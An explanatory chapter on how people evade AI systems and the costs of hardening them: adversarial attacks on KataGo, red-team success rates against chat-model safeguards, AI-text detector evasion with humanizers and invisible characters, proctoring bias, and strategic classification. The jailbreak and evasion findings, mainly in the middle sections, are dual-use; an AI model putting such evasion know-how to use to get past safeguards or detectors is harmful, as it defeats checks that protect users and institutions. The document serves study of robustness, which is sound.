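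A team with a 1% chance of winning each game would practically never win ten in a row. Even a team with a 74% chance would win all of any given ten games only about 5% of the time. The strategy's win rate must therefore have been far above the overall rate, at least for players this good.

OpenAI had switched off the program's learning for the event, so teams could repeat whatever worked (WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*). The event also ended before the strategy had much time to spread. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said afterwards that players had pooled every weakness they noticed but had found none of the easy exploits that work on hand-programmed bots. He thought more training could teach the program to deal with invisibility. However, training would not change the parts of its behavior that were scripted. OpenAI didn't run the event again,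 so nobody found out how the winning strategy would have done against a retrained version.

### A blind spot in Go programs

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Programs have played better than any person for years. One of the strongest, KataGo, is free to download and learned mainly by playing against itself.

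In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These programs could test KataGo's response to any position but could not see its internal workings.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending games too early, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. After the researchers added a rule against ending early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games it played against the patched version. They then trained a different attack, which took about 100 times as much computation as the first, partly because they also trained it against KataGo with much deeper search.

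The second attacker plays badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the danger one move before it loses the ring. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. At ten million positions, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

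Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, studied the games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

In ordinary play, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 with two extra stones. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, and Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026). Using the trick, Pelrine, a much weaker player, could give his opponent nine extra stones and still win.

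Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone finding the weakness. Discovering it took a great deal of computation, but anyone good enough at Go could then exploit it by hand, and people have also used it to beat several other top Go programs.

### Three attempts to fix KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began running a small share of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions where the trick was already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker no longer won when KataGo searched even slightly, but Wang and colleagues retrained the attacker and it began to win again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo with more than twice as much of this defensive training.

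| KataGo version | Attacker | Positions KataGo examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defense | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0 of 50 |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Same as above | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Newly retrained | 65,536 | 56% |

The attackers and amounts of search differ between rows, so the table doesn't show a steady trend in either direction, but it does show that a year and a half of patches had not removed the weakness. Another attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version with a trick that did not involve rings, though it won less often when KataGo searched more.

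Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which they trained a defender against the latest attacker, then a new attacker against the improved defender. Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it had trained on. But the last attacker still won 42% of games against the last defender, even when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move.

They then trained a new attacker against only the finished defender, using less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the defender. The nine rounds had made the defender harder to beat, but the new attacker still won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. It won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096.

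KataGo's developer had suggested that the program might be vulnerable because its neural network builds up its analysis of the board from small neighboring areas. So Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. An adapted attacker won 78% of games against it.

The most likely remaining cause is how these programs learn. Rings are rare in the games a program plays against itself, so it gets little practice with them, and they come in a huge number of variations. Training on some variations did not reliably carry over to others, although a person can explain the danger to a beginner.

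Stopping any one attack took little computing, but finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much computing as the defense did in the nine-round experiment. Tseng and colleagues suggest that finding varied attacks with less computing might eventually produce a program that no longer loses this way. They also suggest updating the program while attackers are probing it, since their attackers always trained against a fixed version. Most operators limit how much outsiders can test a system, which also makes evasion harder, although Pelrine managed with game records alone.

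### What more capable models fix

Many simple tricks work because a model has learned too narrow a proxy, and a model with broader training may have learned a better one. For example, newer face recognition algorithms handle masks much better, and Gemini 1.5 Flash performed well on the odd rotations that caused errors in specialized image networks.

Disguised wording has also largely stopped getting harmful requests past the safeguards of some of the newest chat models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), 50,000 disguised attempts succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Attackers who adapted to the model's answers did far better, and the study concluded that the remaining weakness lay in context rather than wording.

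Newer models were not always harder to fool. Across the study's attacks, the success rate fell from 5.76% against Opus 4.8 to 2.72% against its successor, Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% against the next update, Fable 5.1. Part of the rise came from Fable 5.1 answering more of the test prompts (76.4%, compared with 56.1% for Fable 5), which gave attackers more chances to succeed.

Training against a changing attacker may work better for language models than it did for Go programs. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained a model against an attacker that learned alongside it, and the model's resistance to malicious instructions rose fairly steadily on tests not used in training. As the model learned to resist each strategy, the attacker moved on to another. But attackers in this setup tended to settle on a narrow range of strategies, which limits what the model can learn. The defended Go programs had also done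 well until someone trained a new attacker against the finished version.

Moderating other people's posts is a different job from guarding a chat model against harmful requests, and the 2026 studies of language models as moderators are less encouraging. Two newer models did worse than GPT-4o-mini against the code words that Fillies and colleagues tested, and a small model trained on labeled examples beat much larger ones on Chinese short videos. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's strongest ones may do better. The results still suggest that a moderator needs both general ability and recent examples of the signs a community uses.

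Some tricks don't depend on the model making a mistake. Cloned number plates and borrowed faces work even when the software reads them correctly. When a community gives an everyday word a second meaning, even a model that knows both meanings may not be able to tell from the post alone which one the writer means.

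## Who pays when a system is hardened against evasion?

An operator who learns that people are getting past a system can lower its threshold, widen its rules or start counting new behavior as suspicious. Each change also affects people who never tried to evade the system.

Suppose 10,000 people take an exam and 200 of them cheat. A detector catches 80% of the cheaters and wrongly flags 1% of the honest candidates. Then a trick for evading the detector spreads, and it catches only 20% of the cheaters. The operator lowers the threshold for flagging, which raises the catch rate to 50% and the false alarm rate to 5%.

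| Stage | Cheaters flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trick | 160 | 98 | 62% |
| After the trick spreads | 40 | 98 | 29% |
| After the operator lowers the threshold | 100 | 490 | 17% |

The trick hurts honest candidates even before the operator responds. The detector still flags 98 of them, but they are now most of the people flagged, so an examiner who has learned to trust a flag will be wrong more often. Lowering the threshold then catches 60 more cheaters but flags 392 more honest people, or about 6.5 for each extra cheater. Examiners have 590 cases to review instead of 138, so with the same staff they can give each case less than a quarter of the time.

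These figures are invented. An operator who improves the detector itself may catch more cheaters without flagging more honest people. The real cases below include both outcomes.

### Students whose faces the software missed

Proctoring products often flag a student whose face disappears from the webcam picture. The same rule flags students whose faces are in full view when the software fails to detect them.

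*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022) examined reports from Respondus Monitor, a widely used proctoring product, on 357 students in four science courses at the University of Louisville in fall 2020. On average, the software detected lighter-skinned students' faces for 92% of the exam and darker-skinned students' faces for 78%. Darker-skinned students received an average of 6.07 flags per exam, compared with 1.91 for students with medium skin tones and 1.19 for lighter-skinned students. Women with the darkest skin received the most flags.

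The researchers then watched the 298 recordings that were still available. They found no significant difference between the groups in apparent cheating or in how often students moved out of the camera's view. Twelve students showed possible signs of cheating, and the software had rated eight of them low priority for review. As in the Twente experiment, a student could apparently cheat without the software detecting it.

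Students with darker skin were slightly more likely to sit with the light behind or beside them, which may explain a small part of the gap. Proctoring companies recommend that these students shine extra light on themselves, so the students must make up for the software's weakness. Extra light doesn't always help. The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* describes a law student, Areeb Khan, whose face another exam program could not identify even in the brightest room of his apartment. He suspected his dark skin was the reason.

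The Louisville study covers one version of one product and does not show how many students faced an accusation. The university's records list only three reported cheating cases in which instructors used the software's output, always as supporting evidence. But instructors told the researchers that many cases never reach the formal process. *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring* (Woldeab and Brothen, 2021) reports that fear of a wrongful flag is widespread, though it did not directly lower the exam scores of the 237 students surveyed. Those students had higher marks than the rest of their class, so the result may not hold for weaker students.

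### Writers whom AI-text detectors flag

In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors on essays written by people. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports that the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English-test essays by Chinese students, but only 5.1% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their wording more predictable, and many detectors of the time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI text.

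The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) reports that Taylor Hahn, an instructor, saw Turnitin's software flag international students far more often than others. In one case it flagged most of a paper that Hahn had watched a student develop through an outline and drafts.

Newer results show that how often non-native writers are falsely flagged now depends heavily on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native writers had produced before ChatGPT existed. One detector flagged practically none of them, and several flagged almost all. After human editors polished the English, one detector's false-alarm rate rose from 25% to 32%, while another's fell from 17% to 8%. The data came from an editing company that employs one of the researchers. The study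 also had no comparison group of native writers, so it can't show how much more often non-native writers are flagged.

Bias against non-native writers also depends on the language. Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias in Czech. Learners of Czech make more grammatical mistakes, which make their writing less predictable, and this outweighs the effect of a small vocabulary.

A detector with no false alarms on unedited writing can still treat groups differently once writers use AI to correct their English. Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, asked two AI models to make 72 abstracts published in 2021 or earlier more readable. The detector GPTZero flagged none of the originals, but it labeled 25% of the edited abstracts by non-native English speakers as entirely AI-written, compared with 11% of those by native speakers. Pratama inferred who was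 a native speaker from the country of the author's institution, which is only a rough guide.

People who disguise their use of AI may face less risk of being flagged than people who openly use it to rewrite their own work. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested GPTZero and Pangram's detector on 642 abstracts. Neither flagged any original from 2013 to 2015. When an AI model had rewritten only the author's own abstract, GPTZero flagged 38% to 49% and Pangram's detector flagged 64% to 80%. When AI-written versions were run through a "humanizer", both detectors flagged about 4% or fewer. Tests in 2025 had found that Pangram's detector caught most humanized text, so humanizers may have become better at evading it since.

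The comparison is imperfect. The AI model was told to improve the prose in general, not just correct the grammar, and a university could reasonably object to that. Karr and colleagues also did not check whether the humanized abstracts still made scientific sense. Even so, a student who openly uses AI to improve a draft can be more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write the essay and then disguises it.

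Turnitin chose early on to miss more AI writing to protect honest students. Its chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, told BestColleges that it let about 15% of AI writing through to keep false alarms under 1% (Drozdowski, *Testing Turnitin's New AI Detector*). The company has since added a feature to catch text from humanizers, because it says these tools make it harder for teachers to verify students' work (THE Journal, *New Turnitin Bypasser Detection Feature Helps Identify Use of AI Humanizer Tools*, 2025).

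Hardening of this kind doesn't have to hurt honest writers. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) altered both AI-written and human text with tricks such as adding invisible characters. Researchers usually test these tricks only on AI-written text, but formatting and editing can alter human writing too. With each detector's threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary human text, some detectors flagged nearly all of the altered human documents. A stronger version of one detector flagged 99.9% of them, while a weaker version flagged 2%.

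A simple clean-up step that removed the invisible characters before the detector read the text cut one detector's false alarm rate from 98.5% to 1%. This helped honest writers as much as the operator. A broader clean-up, which replaced many more characters that resemble ordinary letters, raised false alarms on unaltered human text for four of the nine detectors. No clean-up could undo a trick that replaced words with synonyms.

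Some universities have decided the risk to students is too high. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites research on the unreliability of AI detectors and their bias against students whose first language isn't English.

### Words with more than one meaning

Filters that look for disguised or coded terms can catch people who use the same words innocently. In July 2021 a Black creator, Ziggi Tyler, showed that TikTok's marketplace for matching creators with advertisers rejected profiles containing phrases such as "Black Lives Matter". TikTok apologized and said its hate speech filter had flagged combinations of words regardless of their order, and in one case had combined "Black" with the letters "die" in "audience". Searching inside words and ignoring their order helps a filter catch altered spellings but also produces this kind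 of mistake.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed" about anyone on its list of dangerous people. It treated the word, often translated as "martyr", as praise, which saved moderators from working out what each speaker meant. But people also use the word in news reports and neutral discussion, and for victims of crime or accidents. In March 2024 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, reported that "shaheed" led to more removals than any other word or phrase on Meta's platforms, and asked the company to end the blanket rule. Meta agreed that year to relax it. The Board's comparison counts justified and mistaken removals together, so it doesn't give a false alarm rate.

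### Treating avoidance as suspicious

An operator who can't see through a disguise can flag the disguise itself, as Hong Kong did when it banned masks at protests. This works well when honest people have little reason to do the same thing. Few drivers would fit a ghost plate, which cameras can't read, unless they wanted to avoid a charge, so the plate is a fairly reliable sign of evasion. But many people use a VPN, own a second phone or prefer not to talk to their neighbors for ordinary reasons, so flagging those behaviors would also catch honest people.

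Suppose police are looking for 1,000 people in a region of a million. Half of those 1,000 use a VPN, and so do 5% of everyone else. A rule that flags VPN users would flag 500 of the people the police want and 49,950 others, so about 1% of the flags would be correct. The police could still believe that the rule works, because a wanted person is ten times as likely as anyone else to use a VPN.

Authorities in Xinjiang, in northwest China, have treated avoidance as suspicious on a large scale. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) draws on researchers' work between January 2018 and February 2019 to reverse engineer an app that officials there use to communicate with the region's central policing system. The report found that the system gathers data about people and flags those it rates as potentially threatening. Officials then investigate them, and have sent some to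 political education camps. The behaviors listed in the app for officials to watch for included avoiding the front door and having little contact with neighbors. The app also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including many VPNs, and the system flagged people who used a phone registered to someone else.

The researchers had the officials' app, so they could see the categories more clearly than they could see how the central system weighed them. Chinese authorities have defended surveillance in Xinjiang as a way to fight terrorism. Human Rights Watch says the region's campaign against terrorism has subjected 13 million Turkic Muslims to heightened repression.

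A rule like this also takes a choice away from people who aren't evading anything. They can get a little privacy only by acting in a way that looks suspicious, so their safest course is to let the system see everything.

### Phones that change hands

Some systems track people by tracking their devices, which fails when a device changes hands. The Intercept (2014) reported that the US National Security Agency located targets for drone strikes by tracking their SIM cards. A former drone operator said that some Taliban leaders, knowing this, had their men put all their SIM cards into a bag at meetings and each take a different one when they left. A strike could then kill whoever was carrying the target's card. Other targets who didn't know about the tracking lent their phones to friends and relatives.

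A White House spokesperson told The Intercept that US assessments did not rely on a single piece of information and declined to discuss operational details. The operator's account does not include a count of the people who died because a card had changed hands.

Ten years later, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, an Israeli military system, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender rated how likely each person in Gaza was to be a militant, and that the army relied heavily on its ratings early in the war. One officer said Palestinians change phones all the time in war, when they lose them or give them to a friend or a wife, so no automatic method could be sure whose number was whose.

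The investigation also cited a book that it attributed to the head of Israel's signals intelligence unit. The book listed changing phones every few months as one feature that could raise a person's rating. A new phone could therefore count against someone who lost their old one while fleeing, and whoever received the old phone could inherit its owner's rating.

The Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders can't test either account against the system.

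### The burden on people who qualify

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller, Dragan and Hardt, 2019) analyzes the same cost in theory. In its model, people can change the features that a system measures, but doing so is costly. The paper defines the social burden as the average cost that people who deserve a favorable decision must incur to get one.

Suppose a lender wants to accept anyone with a credit score of at least 650, and learns that applicants can raise their scores by 50 points without becoming more reliable. The lender raises the cutoff to 700. A reliable applicant with a score of 660 would have qualified under the old cutoff, but now has to spend money or effort to gain another 40 points.

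Milli and colleagues prove that, in their model, the social burden rises or stays the same whenever an institution makes its decisions more accurate by guarding against gaming. The burden is also heavier for groups whose scores understate their members' reliability or whose members find it harder to raise their scores. The researchers illustrate this with credit score data, in which a stricter cutoff widened the gap in burden between Black and white borrowers.

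The model assumes that the operator can only move the cutoff. An operator with a better measure could reduce both gaming and the burden, as Shill and Nandi did by cleaning up text before scoring it. Without one, a darker-skinned student may have to use a lamp, and a student who expects to have to prove that an essay is their own may have to save drafts for months.

### The cost of leaving a system weak

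Operators can reply that weak systems also harm people. A message that Roblox's filter misses can help an adult groom a child. Every copy of the Christchurch video that got past Facebook could reach the families of the dead. A phishing page that a detector misses can cost someone their savings, and a cloned number plate can send fines to the wrong driver. Like a wrongly flagged student, these people did not choose to take part in the contest between evader and operator.

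In the exam example, lowering the threshold flagged about 6.5 more honest people for each extra cheater, so it is worthwhile only if missing a cheater does more than 6.5 times as much harm as flagging an honest person. Whether it does depends largely on what a flag leads to. Lowering the threshold is clearly worthwhile if a moderator spends ten seconds on each of six or seven harmless messages to find one from a predator. It is much harder to defend if each flag brings an accusation of cheating, and harder still if a flag can lead to detention or a missile strike.

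The people who set a detector's threshold seldom have to check its results. Chechitelli writes in *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities* that Turnitin's false alarm rate is not zero, so instructors must apply their own judgment and give students the benefit of the doubt. That is sound advice, but instructors still have to do the checking, and students still have to worry about false alarms.

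An operator can reduce the number of honest people wrongly accused by paying for a careful second check. Suppose the exam body interviews all 590 people whom its stricter detector flags, and the interviewers correctly judge nine out of ten cheaters and nine out of ten honest candidates. It would then accuse 90 cheaters and 49 honest people, so about 65% of its accusations would be right, a slightly higher share than among the detector's flags before the trick spread. The exam body would pay for all the interviews, and 490 honest candidates would still have to sit through one.

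## How robust must a specification be for use in the field?

An organization that orders an AI system needs a specification, which states what the system must do, in which conditions and against whom. Suppose the specification requires 95% accuracy on a test set, labeled cases that the developers kept out of training. The people in those cases had no reason to react to the system, because nobody was using it yet.

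A test measures how often the system gives the right answer on the test cases. In use, people can alter a case, so the operator needs to know how often the system still gives the answer that was right for the original. The test result doesn't guarantee any minimum for that second rate. DARPA's sensor missed every Marine who tried to fool it, though it might have scored perfectly on a test set of walking Marines.

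Accuracy can also hide misses when the cases that matter are rare. If 2% of exam candidates cheat, software that never flags anyone is 98% accurate.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates Goodhart's law with school admissions. Studies have found that students from homes with many books do better at school, so the number of books could help an admissions office predict success. But books are cheap, and parents who knew the rule could fill an attic with books nobody reads.

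The prediction worked at first because families mostly bought books to read them. An exam is harder to undermine this way because a student who studies to raise the score also learns the subject. A proxy fails when people can change it without changing what the operator cares about, and how many people do so depends on how much money or effort it takes.

### The price of a lower score

Hardt and colleagues model this as a game. The operator publishes a rule, and each person then changes their features if the gain is greater than the cost.

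Suppose a system flags everyone with a score of 70 or more. Escaping the flag is worth 20 to each person, and each point of reduction costs *c*. A person with score *s* has to get just below 70, which costs about *c*·(*s* − 70), so evading pays if

*s* < 70 + 20/*c*.

At *c* = 1, everyone who scores between 70 and 90 evades. At *c* = 4, only those below 75 do.

An operator choosing between two features should therefore compare how expensive they are to change as well as how accurate they are. In this invented example, the people whom the system should flag and who score at least 70 are spread evenly between 70 and 100:

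| Feature | Share caught before people react | Cost per point | Who evades | Share caught afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 1 | Scores from 70 to 90 | 32% |
| B | 80% | 4 | Scores from 70 to 75 | 67% |

Feature A wins on any ordinary test set, and feature B wins in use.

The operator can also move the threshold in anticipation of the reaction. With *c* = 1 and a threshold of 50, evading is worthwhile only for people who score below 70, so the system again flags exactly those who score 70 or more. Hardt and colleagues prove that such a shift is close to the best possible rule when the cost of a change depends only on the prices of the old and new states, as with books. But it puts a social burden, of the kind Milli and colleagues describe, on everyone between 50 and 70, and the system falsely flags those among them who don't know the rule.

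Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They roughly estimated how hard it would be for a spammer to change each of 15 features. Removing a link defeats the purpose of the message, for example, while adding words is easy. Their rule beat a standard classifier after even a small amount of gaming, including when these estimates were partly wrong. However, the researchers calculated how spammers would respond from their own estimates and did not test the rule on actual spammers.

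When the effort needed to game a rule follows no simple pattern, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on large problems. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to the more modest goal of finding a rule that no small adjustment would improve. No fast method can always find one unless a widely held assumption in computer science is wrong. An operator therefore can't count on computing a rule that resists gaming, and may do better to look for features that are hard to fake.

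### Paying people in Kenya to fool an app

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) measured how hard it is for real people to change their behavior in a setting like that of Kenya's digital lenders, which base loan decisions partly on how applicants use their phones. The paper reports that one scam artist used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

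The researchers recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded their phone use, such as the number and timing of calls and texts. Regulations kept the team from making real loans, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them. The experiment had three kinds of week:

- In control weeks, everyone who took part received the same payment, whatever they did with their phone.
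- In simple weeks, the app paid for one behavior, for instance 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. People's responses showed how costly each behavior was to change. The number of texts sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people called during working hours.
- In the final weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) for using the phone like a particular type of person, such as a high earner.

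In the final weeks, the researchers randomly assigned people to an ordinary prediction rule or to one adjusted for how hard each behavior is to change. They also gave some people, but not others, the rule's formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn.

High earners tended to make more calls and send fewer texts, so the ordinary rule added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The adjusted rule kept most of the payment for calls but cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents, because people can easily send fewer. In the model, a person changes a behavior by the payment per unit divided by the behavior's cost coefficient, which is 0.035 for texts. The ordinary rule would lead a typical person to send about 11 fewer texts a week, and the adjusted rule about three fewer.

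The table shows the typical error for all the predicted characteristics together, where the error is the gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them.

| Condition | Ordinary rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Payment for fitting the type, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Payment for fitting the type, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

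Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. The adjusted rule was slightly worse than the ordinary rule when nobody had a reason to game it, but 11% better once people could see the rules. When disclosed, its error was only 9.3% above that of the hidden ordinary rule, so the adjustment removed most of the error that disclosure added.

The gain is modest, and several things limit how far it carries over. Both rules predicted poorly to begin with, since phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income. For income alone, the gap between the disclosed rules was too small to distinguish from chance. People also gamed the disclosed ordinary rule less effectively than the researchers' model had predicted, producing an error of $4.64 rather than $7.78. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report in the online appendix that they favored characteristics for which the two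 rules differed, which tends to select cases where gaming matters most.

Secrecy also worked for a while. When the rule was hidden, only 38.5% of the measured changes in behavior went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when people could see it. The researchers kept the rule hidden by never giving anyone a hidden rule for a characteristic whose rule they had already seen. A lender can't stop borrowers from talking to each other, and Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often work out a rule from the decisions it produces.

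Few operators could run such an experiment, but asking people about costs may be a partial substitute. The earlier *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) asked 177 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payment. The costs implied by their answers were too low, but they correlated with the measured costs at 0.75. According to the model in the 2026 appendix, a rule built on surveyed costs would achieve about four fifths of the improvement when predicting income, and none when predicting intelligence.

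Operators more often wait for people to game a rule and then retrain it. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this approach with numbers chosen to show how badly it can go. The original rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 in use. After retraining on the gamed data, the error was 1.90 in training and 1,491 in use. The next version was as bad as the first, and the rules were still swinging back and forth after a thousand rounds. The adjusted rule's error was about 7 in both training and use. An operator who chose the rule with the lowest training error would have picked the one with the highest error in use.

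### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (DoDD 3000.09) sets US policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The 2012 version required testing that "will ensure" that the weapons work as expected against "adaptive adversaries". *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) instead requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that they work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

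In an annotated comparison of the two versions, Scharre (2023) calls the new wording on confidence a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no amount of testing can ensure success against an enemy who keeps changing tactics. The phrase about countermeasures gives reviewers a reason to concentrate on cheap, practicable tricks such as painting a truck, rather than impracticable ones such as RAND's printed pattern the size of a football field.

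Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive's glossary also lists decoys, spoofing and other enemy countermeasures among the possible causes of a weapon's failure. Developers can therefore hardly argue that they don't have to consider tricks of this kind.

But the quoted policy doesn't quantify sufficient confidence. It sets no acceptable rate of misses or false alarms, and doesn't specify how much the enemy may know or spend, or how soon the weapon must cope with a new trick. The directive covers every kind of autonomous weapon and could hardly set one figure for all of them, so those numbers have to come from each weapon's requirements. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, explains that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Developers must instead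 qualify for an exemption or pass a review by senior officials, who in practice decide how much confidence is enough.

The directive specifically requires a weapon to stop or get further input from its operator if it can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. This rule helps when the weapon can detect a problem, but not when it mistakes a wooden decoy for a rocket launcher, because by its own measurements the attack is going as planned.

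### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers many of the civilian systems that people try to evade, but not systems used only for military purposes. It lists software that monitors students for cheating as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life.

The EU has postponed these duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include exam monitoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products, such as machinery, that already fall under EU safety laws.

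The EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers to state their system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page adds that cybersecurity measures should address adversarial examples, the law's term for inputs designed to make a model fail. But the appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act does not clearly define its main terms. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15.

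Two gaps in the article matter most for cheap countermeasures. A provider could measure accuracy on people who had no reason to evade the system, and the figure in the instructions would be of little use to a university judging how the system performs on exams that count. The article also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's weaknesses. A student who hides notes from the webcam is an authorized user, so it is unclear whether this requirement covers the people who most often evade proctoring software.

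The duty to perform consistently may fill part of the gap. Software that catches 80% of cheaters in its first year and 20% in its third is hardly consistent, even if its score on the original test set never changes. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, which could settle the question before the duties take effect.

### The parts of a usable specification

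Neither text gives a developer enough to build to, and the failures in earlier sections suggest what is missing.

The specification has to describe the property the operator cares about, not a proxy for it. For example, "detect anyone who comes within 50 meters" covers a man disguised as a fir tree, but "detect people walking" does not. The specification also needs a threat model that names the evaders and states how much money, time and knowledge each has and how many attempts each can make, since a system that stops a bored teenager may not stop a company that sells cheating services.

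The tolerated miss rate should apply after evaders have adapted to the system. The specification must also set a false-alarm ceiling, because a system could meet any miss rate by flagging everyone. It also needs a response time, counted from when a new trick first works, not from when the operator notices it. It should state what happens if the system falls short of these requirements.

The following invented example is for software that monitors a university's exams at home. It covers 10,000 candidates, of whom about 200 cheat.

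| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Intended property | Candidates answer without notes, software or other people's help |
| Named evaders | Candidates acting alone or sharing tips with classmates, but not paid cheating services |
| Their budget | $100, a week of preparation, knowledge of what the software flags, and two practice exams |
| Tolerated miss rate after adaptation | 50% |
| False-alarm ceiling | 1% of honest candidates |
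| Response time | 30 days from the first successful use of a new trick |
| On failure | The next exam takes place in an exam room, and no student faces a penalty because of a flag alone |

The specification can allow this miss rate because the penalty is large. Suppose a student gains 100 by cheating undetected and loses 400 if caught. On average, cheating then leaves the student worse off if the chance of getting caught is above 20%. If the software flags half the cheaters and interviewers correctly identify nine out of ten of those, the chance is 45%. The margin above 20% allows for students who underestimate the risk.

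The false-alarm ceiling depends on how much staff time is available. The software would flag 100 cheaters and 98 honest candidates, and interviewing all 198 for half an hour each would take 99 hours. A university that can't spare that time needs a lower ceiling, and may have to miss more cheaters to meet it.

Proctorio missed all six cheaters in the Twente researchers' test. Software that caught half of all cheaters would do that less than 2% of the time, so Proctorio, as tested, would almost certainly fail this specification. The university would also have to find out when a new trick first worked, and it can't rely on the software's flags for that. Measuring the miss rate while people are trying to raise it is a problem for the evaluation.

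The university should decide openly whether its specification covers cheating services. Leaving them out makes the target achievable, but the exam is then only suitable where few students would pay for such a service. The specification for a doctors' or accountants' licensing exam would have to cover them.

### Four ways to meet it, or not

People who agree on a specification can still disagree about how to meet it. Hardening the model is the obvious choice when a trick exploits a narrow proxy. In the scoring example, hardening raises *c*, the cost of each point. But it does little against cloned number plates, and the Go programs still had their weakness after repeated repairs.

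Others would rather harden the system around the model, for instance with thermal cameras or test centers. This doesn't require anyone to foresee the trick, but it costs more, and honest people bear part of that cost. An extra check helps only if the trick that fools the model doesn't also defeat it, so a tired operator who approves whatever the model finds adds very little.

Deterrence reduces the value of evasion without changing *c*. Suppose random checks expose one evader in five, who then gains nothing and incurs a penalty of 30. Evading is now worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 10 instead of 20, so at *c* = 1 only people who score below 80 evade. With a penalty of 80, evading is worth nothing. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies this audit risk as neglected in the theory.

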